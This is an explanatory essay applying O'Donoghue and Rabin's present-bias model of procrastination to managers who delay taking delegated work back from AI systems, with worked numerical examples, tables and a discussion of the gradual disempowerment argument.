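# Options for taking work back from AI and whether they cause procrastination

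## What does it mean to put off taking work back from AI?

Handback means that a person or firm takes back a task or decision they delegated to an AI system. Suppose a manager lets an AI system write the weekly sales report that her team used to write. It does the job well enough, and within a few months it is writing most of the team's other reports too. The manager then decides that people should do some of this work again. She could insist on approving each draft before it goes out, have the team resume the sales report and leave the rest to the AI, or hire two analysts and rebuild the team. Each of these handback options takes a different amount of time or money now and brings different benefits later. She intends to choose one, but a year later she still hasn't, and the AI is still writing these reports.

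She may have changed her mind, or she may be waiting to see what the next version of the system can do. Or she may still want the work back, and would take it back today if the only alternative were never to do so, but each week she puts it off to the next, sincerely expecting to act then. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) built a mathematical model of people who behave this way in *Choice and Procrastination*, with retirement savings, tax returns and papers awaiting revision in mind. Applying their model to AI is an inference, and a fairly big one when a firm delegated the work.

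The difficulties of taking work back from AI come early. Somebody has to relearn how to put the report together, which figures to distrust and who to call about them. Recruiting takes months of attention. For a while the work is slower, and it may be worse. It is hard to say how large these difficulties are for real firms, but older research on automation explains why people would have to relearn anything. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in a 1983 paper, as summarised in Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026), that when a machine takes the routine cases and leaves the exceptions to a person, that person gets less of the practice that the exceptions demand.

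The benefits of taking work back come later and recur every week. A team that writes its own report keeps the skill of writing it and is better placed to catch mistakes. Endsley and Kiris (1995), another study on Collins's list, found that operators who are "out of the loop" have more trouble detecting errors and stepping in than people who do the same task by hand. A firm that can do the work itself can also negotiate better when its AI supplier raises the price. How much the manager gains depends on the option. Approving each draft takes little effort, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many requests may end up approving by rule of thumb.

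Some people want control back even when the AI has done good work. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students tried a general-purpose AI agent, and most rated the email it wrote as adequate or good. But all 20 picked the lack of a confirmation step before sending as the riskiest part of the task. The paper calls this mixture delegation regret. A sample of 20 students can show that the feeling exists, but it gives little evidence of how common it is.

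Taking work back from AI is not always a good idea. Collins himself has argued for giving more decisions to AI, citing a large body of research since Paul Meehl's 1954 book that shows statistical prediction outperforming human judgement in some domains. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated game in which players can delegate or decide for themselves, and delegating to a ready-made agent works best in the long run. What people want also varies with the task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey in which people trusted AI least for mental health and emotional support, and those who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation. If the AI's sales report is better than the team's and nobody minds, a manager who never gets round to taking the work back may have lost nothing.

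### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers such decisions across a whole economy. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of voluntary transfers to AI, without any AI system seizing power. On this account, markets and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation. Competition reduces that need by pushing firms to cede control to AI, since those that keep strict human oversight fall behind rivals that don't. Once a task looks like a candidate for automation, firms and workers stop investing in the human skill for it, which the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment", and this makes the transfer even more likely. Workers and unions lose leverage because employers have an alternative to them. Economic power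 also brings political and cultural influence, so protections in one sphere tend to give way under pressure from another. The loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

Putting off taking work back matters here because the argument depends on work staying with AI once it is handed over. If people routinely took work back whenever they regretted handing it over, that would limit the drift. Kulveit and colleagues use incentives and competition to explain why this doesn't happen. Procrastination would be a further cause, though adding it to their explanation is an inference. It could operate where competition is weak, as in a firm with comfortable margins whose manager sees the problem clearly and has the authority to fix it. It also bears on the objection that people would notice what was happening and stop it, since a procrastinator has noticed and intends to stop it,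 but delays. None of this shows that the wider scenario is right. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for sharing the assumption that technical progress in AI continues without interruption.

### Present bias

People tend to give extra weight to whatever happens now. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. The paper suggests that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours. But on the morning of 1 April, most people would put the job off and accept the extra hour, even though only the timing of the choice has changed.

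Economists usually write this down with two parameters:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the person's well-being, or utility, in the current period, u₁ is her utility in the next period, and so on. The discount factor δ represents ordinary, consistent impatience. If δ is 0.98 a week, each further week of waiting takes 2 per cent off the value of whatever she is waiting for. The parameter β represents present bias. It multiplies all future utility, however distant, and is below 1 for a present-biased person. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.98, an hour of drudgery next week weighs 0.686 as much as an hour today, while an hour in week eleven weighs 0.98 as much as an hour in week ten.

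*Now or Later?*, a lecture on procrastination (Crawford 2014), gives an example in which exercising takes effort valued at 6 on the day and brings benefits worth 8 later, with β = ½ and δ = 1. Exercising today is worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2, so the person doesn't do it. Seen from today, exercising tomorrow is worth ½ × (8 − 6) = 1, so she plans to do it then and would gladly commit to it now. Without a binding commitment, she makes the first calculation again tomorrow, gets −2 again, and puts off exercising once more.

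Research on procrastination draws on older ideas. According to *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015), Robert Strotz studied preferences that shift over time in 1956 and distinguished people who foresee the shift from people who do not. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used the β-δ formula in 1968 to study altruism between generations, and David Laibson applied it to individual self-control in 1994. In 1991, George Akerlof was the first to take seriously what follows when people fail to foresee their own bias.

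The formula applies to utility, and O'Donoghue and Rabin insist that it does not apply directly to when money changes hands. They cite an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that compared choices about money with choices about real effort and found present bias only for effort. A new analyst's salary is therefore a poor example of an immediate burden. The manager's own interviewing and briefing, and her embarrassment over a few bad reports, are better examples. If she bears those burdens while the firm collects most of the benefits, she may also hold back for that reason, which is separate from present bias.

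### What people expect of themselves

In the model, whether she acts depends on her believed present bias, β̂, as well as her actual present bias, β. β̂ is the value of β that she thinks she will have in future. A naive person has β̂ = 1. She is biased today but believes she will be free of the bias from next week on. A sophisticated person has β̂ = β and predicts her own future conduct exactly. A partially naive person has β̂ between β and 1, so she expects some present bias but underestimates how much.

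Sarver's (2024) lecture notes, *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, use a term paper to show how naive and sophisticated students differ. The student must write the paper in one of four periods, and the effort required rises from 3 to 5, 8 and then 13. The reward is the same whenever she writes it, and there is no ordinary discounting. A student without present bias writes it in the first period, when the effort is 3. Now let β = ½, so that future effort counts half as much as present effort. The naive student compares 3 now with half of 5, and waits. In the second period she compares 5 with half of 8, and waits again. She keeps waiting until the last period, when the effort is 13. The sophisticated student also waits in the first period, but in the second she knows that she would put the paper off in the third and end up with the 13, so she writes it right away, with an effort of 5.

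*Doing It Now or Later* defines procrastination as waiting when a person with the same δ and no present bias would act, so both biased students procrastinate. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin use a stricter definition, under which a person procrastinates only if she never completes any task even though at least one is worth doing now, with future benefits discounted by β. Crawford's exerciser never exercises, but she isn't procrastinating in this stricter sense because exercising today is currently worth less to her (−2) than never exercising (0).

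O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that endless delay results from using a simple model, which has no deadlines and in which the person does not learn from her broken plans. They expect real people to learn eventually, but slowly, and without applying what they learn from one kind of task to another.

### The case of a single option

Suppose a naive manager has only one handback option. It costs her c in the week she carries it out and yields a benefit v every week after that, forever. Discounted by δ alone, those benefits sum to δv/(1 − δ), or 49v when δ = 0.98. The option's long-run value, which leaves out present bias, is that sum minus c.

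If she acts now, she feels the whole of the cost and marks down the benefits:

βδv/(1 − δ) − c

If she leaves it until next week, she marks down the cost as well, and everything arrives a week later:

βδ × [δv/(1 − δ) − c]

Being naive, she takes it for granted that next week she really will act. So she compares these two amounts and nothing else. Most of the terms cancel, and she acts now if

βδv ≥ c(1 − βδ)

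The left side is the value she places today on the one week's benefit she would lose by waiting. The right side is how much smaller the cost seems from a week away. If the inequality fails, she waits, and because the comparison is the same every week, she waits forever.

With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.98, a naive manager acts now only if v/c is at least about 0.46, so one week's benefit must equal nearly half the cost. For a manager with no present bias, the threshold is about 0.02. Under the strict definition, delay counts as procrastination only if acting now is better than never acting, which requires v/c to be at least (1 − δ)/(βδ), or about 0.03. A naive manager therefore procrastinates on any option whose ratio is between roughly 0.03 and 0.46.

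In option A, the team takes back only the sales report, at a cost of 10 and with a weekly benefit of 5. The table also lists two options with the same cost but smaller benefits.

| Weekly benefit (cost 10) | Long-run value | Worth now, if she acts this week | Worth now, if she plans it for next week | What the naive manager does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (option A) | 235 | 161.5 | 161.2 | Acts at once |
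| 4 | 186 | 127.2 | 127.6 | Procrastinates |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | −1.4 | 1.5 | Never acts, but does not procrastinate in the strict sense |

She carries out option A immediately because acting looks better than waiting by 0.3. With a weekly benefit of 4 she never acts, although the middle row shows that each week's delay looks better than acting by only about 0.4. She only ever decides whether to wait another week, but a year of these delays loses her about 121 of the option's long-run value of 186.

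The numbers are illustrative. A weekly δ of 0.98 compounds to 0.35 a year, which is very steep if it reflects only impatience. It makes more sense if δ also covers the chance that the benefits stop because the firm drops the report or the manager changes jobs. The rule hardly depends on δ, since the required ratio is still 0.43 at δ = 0.999. The value of β matters far more, and 0.7 is close to the ⅔ that Crawford offers as plausible, but nobody estimated either figure from managers using AI.

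The length of the period matters most. A week is the natural period for a weekly report, but suppose the manager could just as well start tomorrow. Delaying by a day then loses her a benefit of only about 1, while the cost is still 10. That ratio of 0.1 is far below the threshold, so she puts off even option A. O'Donoghue and Rabin raise a related problem for people who study present bias in data. They note that a month of behaviour may be the net result of thirty daily decisions, so a model that treats the month as a single decision can badly misjudge how impatient people are.

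Even with weekly decisions, the manager may put off option A. If the team's skills fade while the AI writes the report, resuming the work takes more effort. Once that effort has risen from 10 to 11, and she expects it to stay there, acting now is worth 160.50 to her and waiting a week is worth 160.52, so she waits. If she foresaw further rises, she would have some reason to hurry. The arrival of a second, more valuable handback option can also be enough to stop her from acting, even if option A takes no more effort than before.

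## How can a better option lead a person to do nothing?

When option A is the only way of taking work back, the manager does it in the first week. Suppose her firm now also offers option B, a full handback, by giving her the budget to hire two analysts so that people could run the whole reporting process again. B's burden is 40 in the week she does it, mostly from interviewing, briefing and embarrassment over early mistakes, and its benefit is 12 a week from then on. B is worth more than twice as much as A in the long run, but in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, a naive manager who has both options takes back nothing.

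### The menu model

The person in the model has the same menu of tasks in every period. Each task has a cost c, which she bears in the period when she does it, and a benefit v, which she receives in every later period. In any period she can do one task or wait. Once she has done a task, she cannot do another.

She therefore has to decide which task to do and when to do it, and the central point of O'Donoghue and Rabin's paper is that she uses different criteria for the two decisions. She picks the task with the largest net benefit over the long term, so a high cost doesn't put her off if enough benefits follow. But when she decides whether to do it today, she mainly compares its cost with one period's benefit, as she would with a single option, because she expects to get most of the benefits whether she acts now or next week.

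The table applies this to the manager, again with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.98. The figures for B are invented for illustration, like those for A.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 40 |
| Weekly benefit | 5 | 12 |
| Long-run value | 235 | 548 |
| Worth now, if she acts this week | 161.5 | 371.6 |
| Worth now, if she plans it for next week | 161.2 | 375.9 |
| Weekly benefit divided by cost | 0.5 | 0.3 |

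Being naive, she assumes that next week she will choose without present bias and will therefore choose B. Waiting looks worth 375.9 to her. Her best option today is also B, worth 371.6, so she waits. Next week she makes the same comparison and waits again. She doesn't fall back on A, because A today is worth only 161.5, less than half of what she expects from waiting another week.

The loss is large by O'Donoghue and Rabin's proposed standard, which is the most long-run value a person can lose by giving in to present bias once. That is (1 − β)/β times the cost of the task that is best in the long run, or about 17 here. The manager loses all 548, about 32 times as much, because she gives in every week. She also does badly by her own present-biased judgement, since in any week she would rather do B at once, or even A, than never do either.

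A person may do one option immediately and put off another forever, even if the two look equally valuable today. Suppose that B is not available, but a recruiter offers a version of it that costs her only 10 and brings in slightly weaker analysts, with a weekly benefit of 11.13. Doing this today would be worth about 372 to her, almost the same as B. Leaving it until next week would be worth only 367, so she does it immediately. By contrast, she would forever put off an option with a cost of 1,000 and a weekly benefit of 400, although its long-run value is 18,600. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that however large a task's long-term net benefit, a person with any degree of naivety will procrastinate if its cost is high enough relative to its per-period benefit.

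Their example is about savings. A person has $10,000 to put away for 30 years, currently in an account that pays 1 per cent. She could easily move it to an account that pays 6 per cent. Because retirement matters so much, she decides to do the job properly and look for an account that pays 6.2 per cent, then puts off the search for years. With annual compounding, $10,000 grows over 30 years to about $13,500 at 1 per cent, $57,400 at 6 per cent and $60,800 at 6.2 per cent. She forgoes a gain of nearly $44,000 while intending to get a further $3,300.

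Someone who expects to switch soon may also choose a starting option less carefully. *Procrastination and Competition Failure* (Andre, Heidhues and colleagues) models consumers who wrongly believe they will soon switch provider. These consumers may fail to pick the best starting offer, which weakens competition for new customers as well as existing ones. A firm that sees its AI arrangement as temporary might examine the contract too little for the same reason, though this is an inference from a model of consumer markets.

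This result depends heavily on the assumption that the manager can do only one task. Doing A now would rule out B for good, which is why it looks so much worse to her than doing B next week. O'Donoghue and Rabin expect their model to overstate how often a person does nothing when she can take a small step first and improve on it later.

### How general is the effect?

The example works for a range of numbers. If A is unchanged and B costs 40, the naive manager does neither A nor B whenever B's weekly benefit is between about 5.6 and 18.3. Below that range, she ignores B and does A at once, and above it, she does B at once.

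Near the bottom of that range, she delays for a very small gain. With a weekly benefit of 5.7, B has a long-run value of 239.3, only 4.3 more than A. If she had to act this week, she would still choose A, which is worth 161.5 to her today, against 155.5 for B. But she expects to have no present bias next week, so she thinks the large effort B requires will bother her less then, and doing B next week looks worth 164.2. She therefore does nothing this week, wrongly believing that she will choose B next week.

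O'Donoghue and Rabin's Proposition 5 generalises this. For any menu from which an even slightly naive person would do something, there is a further task that would make her procrastinate if it were added. No added task would have this effect on a fully sophisticated person.

The proof for naive people uses the gap between the two criteria. For the manager, a bigger option than A is the better plan if each extra unit of cost brings at least 0.029 of extra weekly benefit. But she will only do an option today if it yields about 0.46 a week per unit of its total cost. A sufficiently costly option can always meet the first criterion and fail the second. B costs 30 more than A and yields 7 more a week, or 0.23 per extra unit of cost, which is well above 0.029. But it yields only 0.3 a week per unit of its total cost, which is well below 0.46.

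A sophisticated manager avoids this procrastination because she correctly predicts what she will do next week. If she were going to put B off forever, she would know it, so her choice today would be between B and nothing, and she prefers B. With these numbers, she might wait one week but not two. Adding more options doesn't change this, because whatever was worth doing before is still available.

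According to Proposition 5, a harmful option exists for every naive person. The proposition doesn't show how often real menus contain one. Estimating that would require knowing the costs and benefits that people see in the options they actually have.

The word "never" may also be too strong. The prediction of endless delay depends partly on assuming that the person has the same present bias every day. *Procrastination with variable present bias* (2016) points out that, with a fixed bias, a student with homework either puts it off indefinitely or does not put it off at all. The paper's model instead draws a new value of β at random each day, and the paper studies how much more effort the person can expect to spend than the easiest route requires.

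The same change would eventually get the manager to act. She does B in any week when her β is at least 0.785, assuming that she still expects no bias in future. If her β is that high in one week in ten, and each week is independent of the last, she will take ten weeks on average to act. Having B as an option would still leave her worse off, since she would need a β of only 0.68 to do A if it were her only option, but B would delay her rather than stop her altogether.

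### Which added options are harmless?

For a naive manager, a new option can cause delay only if its long-run value is higher than that of every existing option. Otherwise, she expects no more from waiting than she did before, and her best option today is at least as good as it was. For example, besides A, she might be able to have somebody check the AI's figures now and then, at a cost of 5 and with a weekly benefit of 1. This option has a long-run value of 44, so adding it makes no difference to her. The number of options doesn't matter in the model, so adding B alone does more harm than adding any number of poor options.

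Near-duplicates are usually harmless too. If a new version of A also costs 10 but yields 5.1 a week, she does the new version immediately. The exception is when the original option only just passes her test for acting today, as A does. A version that costs 12 and yields 5.1 has a slightly higher long-run value than A, 237.9 against 235. But it is worth 162.9 to her if she does it today and 163.2 if she plans it for next week, so she puts it off and does nothing today. If A had yielded 8 a week, such a small change would not have stopped her from acting.

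All of this assumes that she already knows the costs and benefits. In practice she might have ten similar ways to return the sales report to the team, with different people and schedules, and feel that she ought to compare them first. If comparing them adds just 1 to the cost of A, she will wait, as she does when fading skills raise the cost from 10 to 11. This would be choice overload, which means choosing less often, or less happily, because comparing many options is hard. It can happen even when no option is much better than the others, whereas B causes delay because it is better.

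A new option can also end the delay. Suppose an agency offers to do most of the interviewing, so that the manager can have everything B provides at a cost of 25 instead of 40. That is worth 386.6 today and 386.2 next week, so she does it at once. The agency's version ends the delay because it has a higher long-run value than B and so replaces B in her plans. The recruiter with the weaker analysts would not help if B were still available, because his version has a long-run value of only 535 and she would keep planning to do B next week.

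Kleinberg and Oren (2014), two computer scientists, study similar problems in *Time-Inconsistent Planning* by representing a project as a network of steps between a start and a goal. A naive person looks for the path that takes the least total effort, but gives extra weight to the effort of the next step. She takes that step, then plans again from where she has arrived. One effect they analyse is "choice reduction", in which removing some of the paths helps her reach the goal more efficiently.

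*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) uses the same model to study how a second party could remove distracting tasks or add shortcuts so that the person completes certain important tasks and reaches the goal.

The manager's director could withdraw the budget for B, which would get A done, with a long-run value of 235. The director could instead pay for the agency, which would get the whole process back, with a long-run value of 563 before the agency's fee. Withdrawing B is also risky if the director has misjudged the manager. If she is sophisticated, she would have carried out B within two weeks, and without it she can achieve less than half as much.

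### Why an option she never carries out matters

Economists usually assume that a person who gains a new option will either switch to it or choose as she did before. *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination* (Freeman, 2016) states this rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, in its usual form. If a person chooses an option from a set, she also chooses it from any subset that contains it. The manager breaks this rule because she does nothing when both A and B are available, but does A when B is removed, even though she could still do nothing.

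As O'Donoghue and Rabin put it, she intends to obey the rule but fails to follow through. With the longer menu, she always plans to do B, the best option on it, and with the shorter one she plans to do A. If she carried out these plans, her choices would be consistent.

This makes it hard to infer what people want from what they do. O'Donoghue and Rabin jokingly draw two "axioms of revealed procrastination" from their results: if someone never does a job, an observer can infer little about her wishes, even if she has no other job in mind, and even less if she has many to choose from. Similarly, if a firm's AI system is still writing its reports after a year, an observer can infer little about whether the firm wants it to.

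*Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation* (Freeman, 2021) shows that comparing what a person does with two related menus can reveal whether she is naive or sophisticated, even though one menu may reveal little. Adding an opportunity to complete a task can change when she completes it, even if she never uses that opportunity. It can make a naive person act later but not earlier, and a sophisticated person act earlier but not later.

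A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose someone has a free theatre ticket that she can use on one of three Saturdays. The plays, in order, are worth 4, 6 and 10 to her when she sees them. She has β = ½ and no ordinary discounting. If only the first two plays are showing, she goes to the first, since 4 now is better than half of 6.

When the third play is added, it is worth 5 from the first Saturday, so a naive person decides to wait for it. But on the second Saturday she compares 6 now with half of 10 and goes to the second play. The third play has delayed her by a week, although she never sees it. A sophisticated person would foresee that if she waited, she would end up going to the second play. That play is worth only 3 from the first Saturday, so she goes to the first.

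The sophisticated person also breaks the rule, but in the other direction. If only the first and third plays were showing, she would wait for the third. Adding the second makes her go on the first Saturday instead. Freeman's draft gives a more familiar example, in which a professor moves the deadline for a large assignment from the start of the exam period to the end. A naive student expects to use the extra time well and starts later. A sophisticated student may realise that if she waits, she will end up writing the assignment just before an important exam, and so finish it earlier than she would have without the extension.

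In Freeman's setting, unlike in the menu model, the person must complete the task exactly once before time runs out, so adding an opportunity can delay her but cannot make her do nothing.

### Higher stakes can make the delay worse

According to O'Donoghue and Rabin's Proposition 6, people with a single option procrastinate less when it matters more, as one would expect. A completely naive person becomes more likely to act as the per-period benefit rises relative to the cost, and as she becomes more patient. There are small exceptions for a partially naive person, but she too will act if the benefit is large enough.

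When a person has several options, higher stakes also work against this effect by making the options that take more effort more attractive, and those are the ones people put off. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this with a naive person with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.8. One of her tasks takes no effort and yields a benefit of 11 per period. The other takes 40 units of effort and yields 20 per period. They then raise the stakes, either by multiplying both benefits or by making her more patient. The table shows how she values each choice today.

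| | Costless task now | Costly task now | Best task next period | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benefits (11 and 20) | 26.4 | 8 | 21.1 (costless) | The costless task, at once |
| Benefits doubled (22 and 40) | 52.8 | 56 | 57.6 (costly) | Procrastinates |
| Benefits quadrupled (44 and 80) | 105.6 | 152 | 134.4 (costly) | The costly task, at once |
| Original benefits, δ = 0.9 | 59.4 | 68 | 75.6 (costly) | Procrastinates |

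With the original benefits, the task that takes effort isn't worthwhile, and she does the effortless one immediately. When the benefits double, the harder task becomes the better plan, but one period of its benefit is still too small to make her put in an effort of 40 today. So she does nothing. She keeps passing up 22 per period that would take no effort, because she expects to do the better task soon. When the benefits double again, she would lose enough by waiting one period that she does the harder task immediately. Greater patience can also lead her to do nothing, because it too makes her switch to the harder plan.

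In this example, she procrastinates only within a fairly narrow range, when the benefits are between 1.6 and about 2.17 times their original size. Below that range she does the costless task at once, and above it she does the costly one at once. Within it, the benefits are large enough to make her plan to do the costly task but not large enough to make her carry out the plan.

The manager already plans to do B, her biggest option, so she has no bigger task to switch to. If all her benefits were multiplied by about 1.53, B's weekly benefit would rise to 18.4 and she would do it. No increase in patience would be enough, because with β = 0.7 even an extremely patient naive person does a task only if its weekly benefit is at least 0.43 times its cost, and B's is 0.3 times its cost.

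Proposition 7 covers menus with what O'Donoghue and Rabin call a maximal productive task, which gives the highest available benefit at the lowest cost for that benefit. Every finite menu has one. Once the stakes are high enough, the person plans to do that task and decides as if it were her only option. If the stakes rise because the benefits of all tasks grow, she will eventually act. If they rise because she becomes more patient, whether she acts depends on the maximal task's cost and benefit, and someone in the manager's position will keep waiting.

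Proposition 8 concerns menus where more effort always brings a little more benefit. If the extra benefit per unit of effort eventually falls towards zero, a sufficiently patient person with any degree of naivety will procrastinate. Even tiny improvements are worth the effort to a patient person because they last so long. The more patient she is, the more ambitious her plan becomes, while the loss from delaying it one period hardly grows.

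For instance, suppose that an effort of c brings a benefit of √(1 + c) in every later period, so zero effort still yields 1. A naive person with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.6 takes the effortless version immediately. If δ is 0.98 instead, she plans an effort of about 599, for a benefit of 24.5 per period. Doing this next period looks worth 412 to her, while the best she could do today is worth 295, so she keeps waiting and never does even the effortless version.

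Taking work back from AI could be somewhat open-ended in this way, since the manager could always train one more person or document the process a little better. But budgets and headcounts limit most such plans, and Proposition 7 applies instead when there is a limit. Which case better describes real firms depends on their options, and nobody can determine that from the model.

Without a ceiling, multiplying the benefits has less predictable effects than raising patience. Like raising patience, it makes the person more ambitious, but it also raises what she loses by waiting one more period, and O'Donoghue and Rabin found no useful general rule for which effect is stronger. Large enough multiples lead her to procrastinate when benefits follow a curve like the square root above, but to do the task when benefits level off towards a maximum, as with c/(ac + 1) for some positive a.

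Raising every option's benefit by the same absolute amount always helps if the increase is large enough. The differences between the options stay the same, so the person has no new reason to prefer the more demanding ones, but each period of delay now loses her more. For the manager, an extra 6.4 a week on both A and B is enough. This could happen if the AI system began making a serious mistake in the sales report that either option would stop. With an extra 7 a week, B is worth 611.7 today and 611.2 next week, so she starts interviewing. If the mistakes were instead spread across all the team's reports, B would prevent more of them than A, and the increase would also strengthen the case for the more ambitious plan.

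O'Donoghue and Rabin also suggest that people with several projects procrastinate less, though this is a conjecture outside their formal model. If a person has a workbench to paint as well as a tax return to do, playing tennis today delays both jobs instead of one. But O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish having more projects from finding the job more unpleasant or the alternative more enjoyable. The more she likes tennis, the more she gives up by doing her taxes today, and the longer she is likely to put them off.

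## How much self-knowledge prevents the delay?

When options A and B are both available, a completely naive manager does nothing, while a sophisticated one carries out B within two weeks. Most people presumably fall in between, knowing that they put things off but not how badly. Earlier economists had studied only the two extremes, and O'Donoghue and Rabin introduced partial naivety to see what happens between them. They conclude that even a mostly sophisticated person can behave very differently from a completely sophisticated one.

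### Tolerance for delay

B is worth 371.6 to the manager if she does it this week, 375.9 if she does it next week and 368.4 if she does it the week after. She would therefore accept a delay of one week but not two. A person's tolerance for delay is the longest delay she would accept.

A sophisticated manager knows that in future weeks she will still tolerate a delay of at most one week. If she expects to do B next week, she waits, because the delay is only one week. If she expects not to do B next week either, waiting would mean a delay of at least two weeks, so she does B today. Her forecast is consistent only if she expects to be ready to act every second week, so she does B in week one or week two. The model does not determine which.

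A partially naive manager tolerates the same delay today but expects to tolerate only a shorter one later. Suppose that her β is 0.7 and she believes it will be 0.8. She thinks that next week, doing B right away will be worth 430.4 to her and waiting another week will be worth 429.6, so she expects to do it then. She accepts a one-week delay, so she waits. But next week her β is still 0.7, and she puts B off again.

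A person who waits today expects to delay at most one period longer than her expected future tolerance. So if her actual tolerance is at least one period longer than the one she expects to have, she waits today and in every later period. For B, this happens if she believes her future β will be about 0.785 or higher. Someone whose β really was 0.785 would do B at once, so a manager who expects to have that β always expects to act next week.

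One measure of the manager's self-knowledge is the share of her present bias that she foresees, (1 − β̂)/(1 − β), which is 0 for a naive person and 1 for a sophisticated one. She has to foresee about 72 per cent of her bias to get B done.

This share depends heavily on how often she can put the decision off. The table compares weekly decisions with daily ones. Both cases use a β of 0.7 and the same yearly discounting, and the daily case spreads B's benefit of 12 a week evenly over seven days. Her actual tolerance is one week if she decides weekly and ten days if she decides daily.

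| Believed β̂ | Share of bias foreseen | Expected tolerance, weekly decisions | What she does | Expected tolerance, daily decisions | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% | 1 week | B in week 1 or 2 | 10 days | B by day 11 |
| 0.72 | 93% | 1 week | B in week 1 or 2 | 9 days | Nothing, ever |
| 0.80 | 67% | None | Nothing, ever | 6 days | Nothing, ever |
| 1.00 | 0% | None | Nothing, ever | None | Nothing, ever |

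The sophisticated manager acts at about the same time in both cases. The partially naive manager needs far more self-knowledge when she decides daily, because misjudging her future tolerance for delay by even one day is enough to keep her from acting. With a β̂ of 0.72, she might expect to do B in ten days and find that wait acceptable. On the tenth day, she finds another ten-day wait acceptable and delays again.

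### How little naivety is enough

O'Donoghue and Rabin's Proposition 1 covers fixed menus with at least one task worth doing now. On some of these menus, nobody procrastinates, whatever she believes about herself. A menu with only option A is an example, since even a completely naive manager does it at once. On other menus, a person acts if she is sophisticated or close to it, and never acts if she is naive enough. For beliefs in between, the outcome may switch back and forth, because a change in β̂ can change which task she expects to do later. So, except in a few knife-edge cases, a person doesn't need perfect self-knowledge to avoid procrastinating in a given situation.

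Under Proposition 2, for any degree of naivety, however slight, there is some menu on which the person procrastinates, even if it has only one task. Suppose the only handback option costs 10 and yields 4.5 a week. Doing it today is worth 144.35 to the manager and doing it next week is worth 144.40, so she slightly prefers to wait. If she believes her β will be 0.71 next week instead of 0.70, she expects to slightly prefer acting then. She therefore waits every week, despite foreseeing 97 per cent of her bias. The two propositions are compatible because the amount of self-knowledge she needs depends on the task.

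Her loss is much larger than her error. She loses the option's entire long-run value of 210.5, about 21 times its cost. According to Proposition 4, such losses have no upper limit, even for a given small degree of naivety, if the menu and the person's patience can both vary. With δ at 0.999, for example, the same manager would put off an option that cost 10 and yielded 4.2 a week, and lose more than 400 times its cost.

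A sophisticated person can also wait a long time, but only when little is at stake. If an option costs 40 and yields 1.5 a week, the manager will tolerate a delay of up to 35 weeks. She might knowingly wait that long and lose about 17 of a long-run value of 33.5. That loss is just under the maximum that O'Donoghue and Rabin's standard allows for giving in to present bias once.

### Learning from broken plans

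The loss in Proposition 4 has no limit partly because the model leaves out deadlines and learning. If the manager learned from her broken plans, she would not need complete self-knowledge to stop delaying. In the weekly version of the example, she would do B as soon as her β̂ fell below 0.785.

O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that people learn quickly, and they point out that a person can recognise her general problem and still underestimate it in each case. A manager may know that she puts things off and still be sure that she will start recruiting on Monday. Taking work back from AI may be especially hard to learn from, since few managers rebuild a team often enough to see a pattern, though this is an inference.

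Faulty memory may slow learning further. Cerrone et al. (2026) cite a study by Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky in which people who overstated their past gym attendance were less aware of their own inconsistency. The paper also cites an experiment by Carrera and colleagues that made people more aware of theirs, so self-knowledge can improve with help.

Employees eventually do some of the things they have put off. *Defined Contribution Pensions* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2002) looked at three American companies where staff originally had to sign up for the retirement plan themselves. Between 26 and 43 per cent had joined after six months in the job, and well over half after three years. These figures make it unlikely that everyone delays forever, but they don't show that the late joiners learned anything about themselves. Some may have joined because they had a free weekend or a pay rise.

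Even if learning ends the delay, it may come too late to save much of B's value. If the manager does B after a year, she has already lost about 356 of its long-run value of 548.

### Do people foresee their own delays?

Choi and colleagues also compared what employees planned with what they did. In January 2001, they surveyed staff at a large American food company about their retirement saving and matched 195 usable responses to the company's records. Two-thirds of respondents said they were saving too little, and the records showed that they did save less than those who were satisfied. Of these undersavers, 35 per cent intended to raise their contributions to the company's retirement plan in the next few months, and more than half of that group meant to do it within a month. Four months later, 86 per cent of those who intended to raise their contributions had not done so.

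The percentages imply that only about 46 people were in this last group, and that six or seven of them followed through. Choi and colleagues call the data hard to interpret because it isn't clear what people mean when they say in a survey that they intend to save more. Some may have given the answer that sounded respectable, and others may have had an unexpected bill. The survey shows the kind of large gap between plans and actions that naivety would produce, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from naivety.

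Experiments can measure self-knowledge more directly by asking people to predict their own choices. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 participants choose, over seven weeks, how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages. Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for any later date, which gives an estimated β of 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants anticipated only 9 to 18 per cent of their present bias, which would put β̂ at about 0.97 or higher.

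People seem to predict others' behavior better than their own. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes a similar experiment by Fedyk, in which β was 0.82. Participants acted as if they expected a β of 1.03 from themselves but 0.87 from other people. Fedyk also found that students underestimated how late they would hand in an assignment but were much more accurate about their classmates. If this holds in offices, the manager's director may be better than she is at predicting when she will start interviewing.

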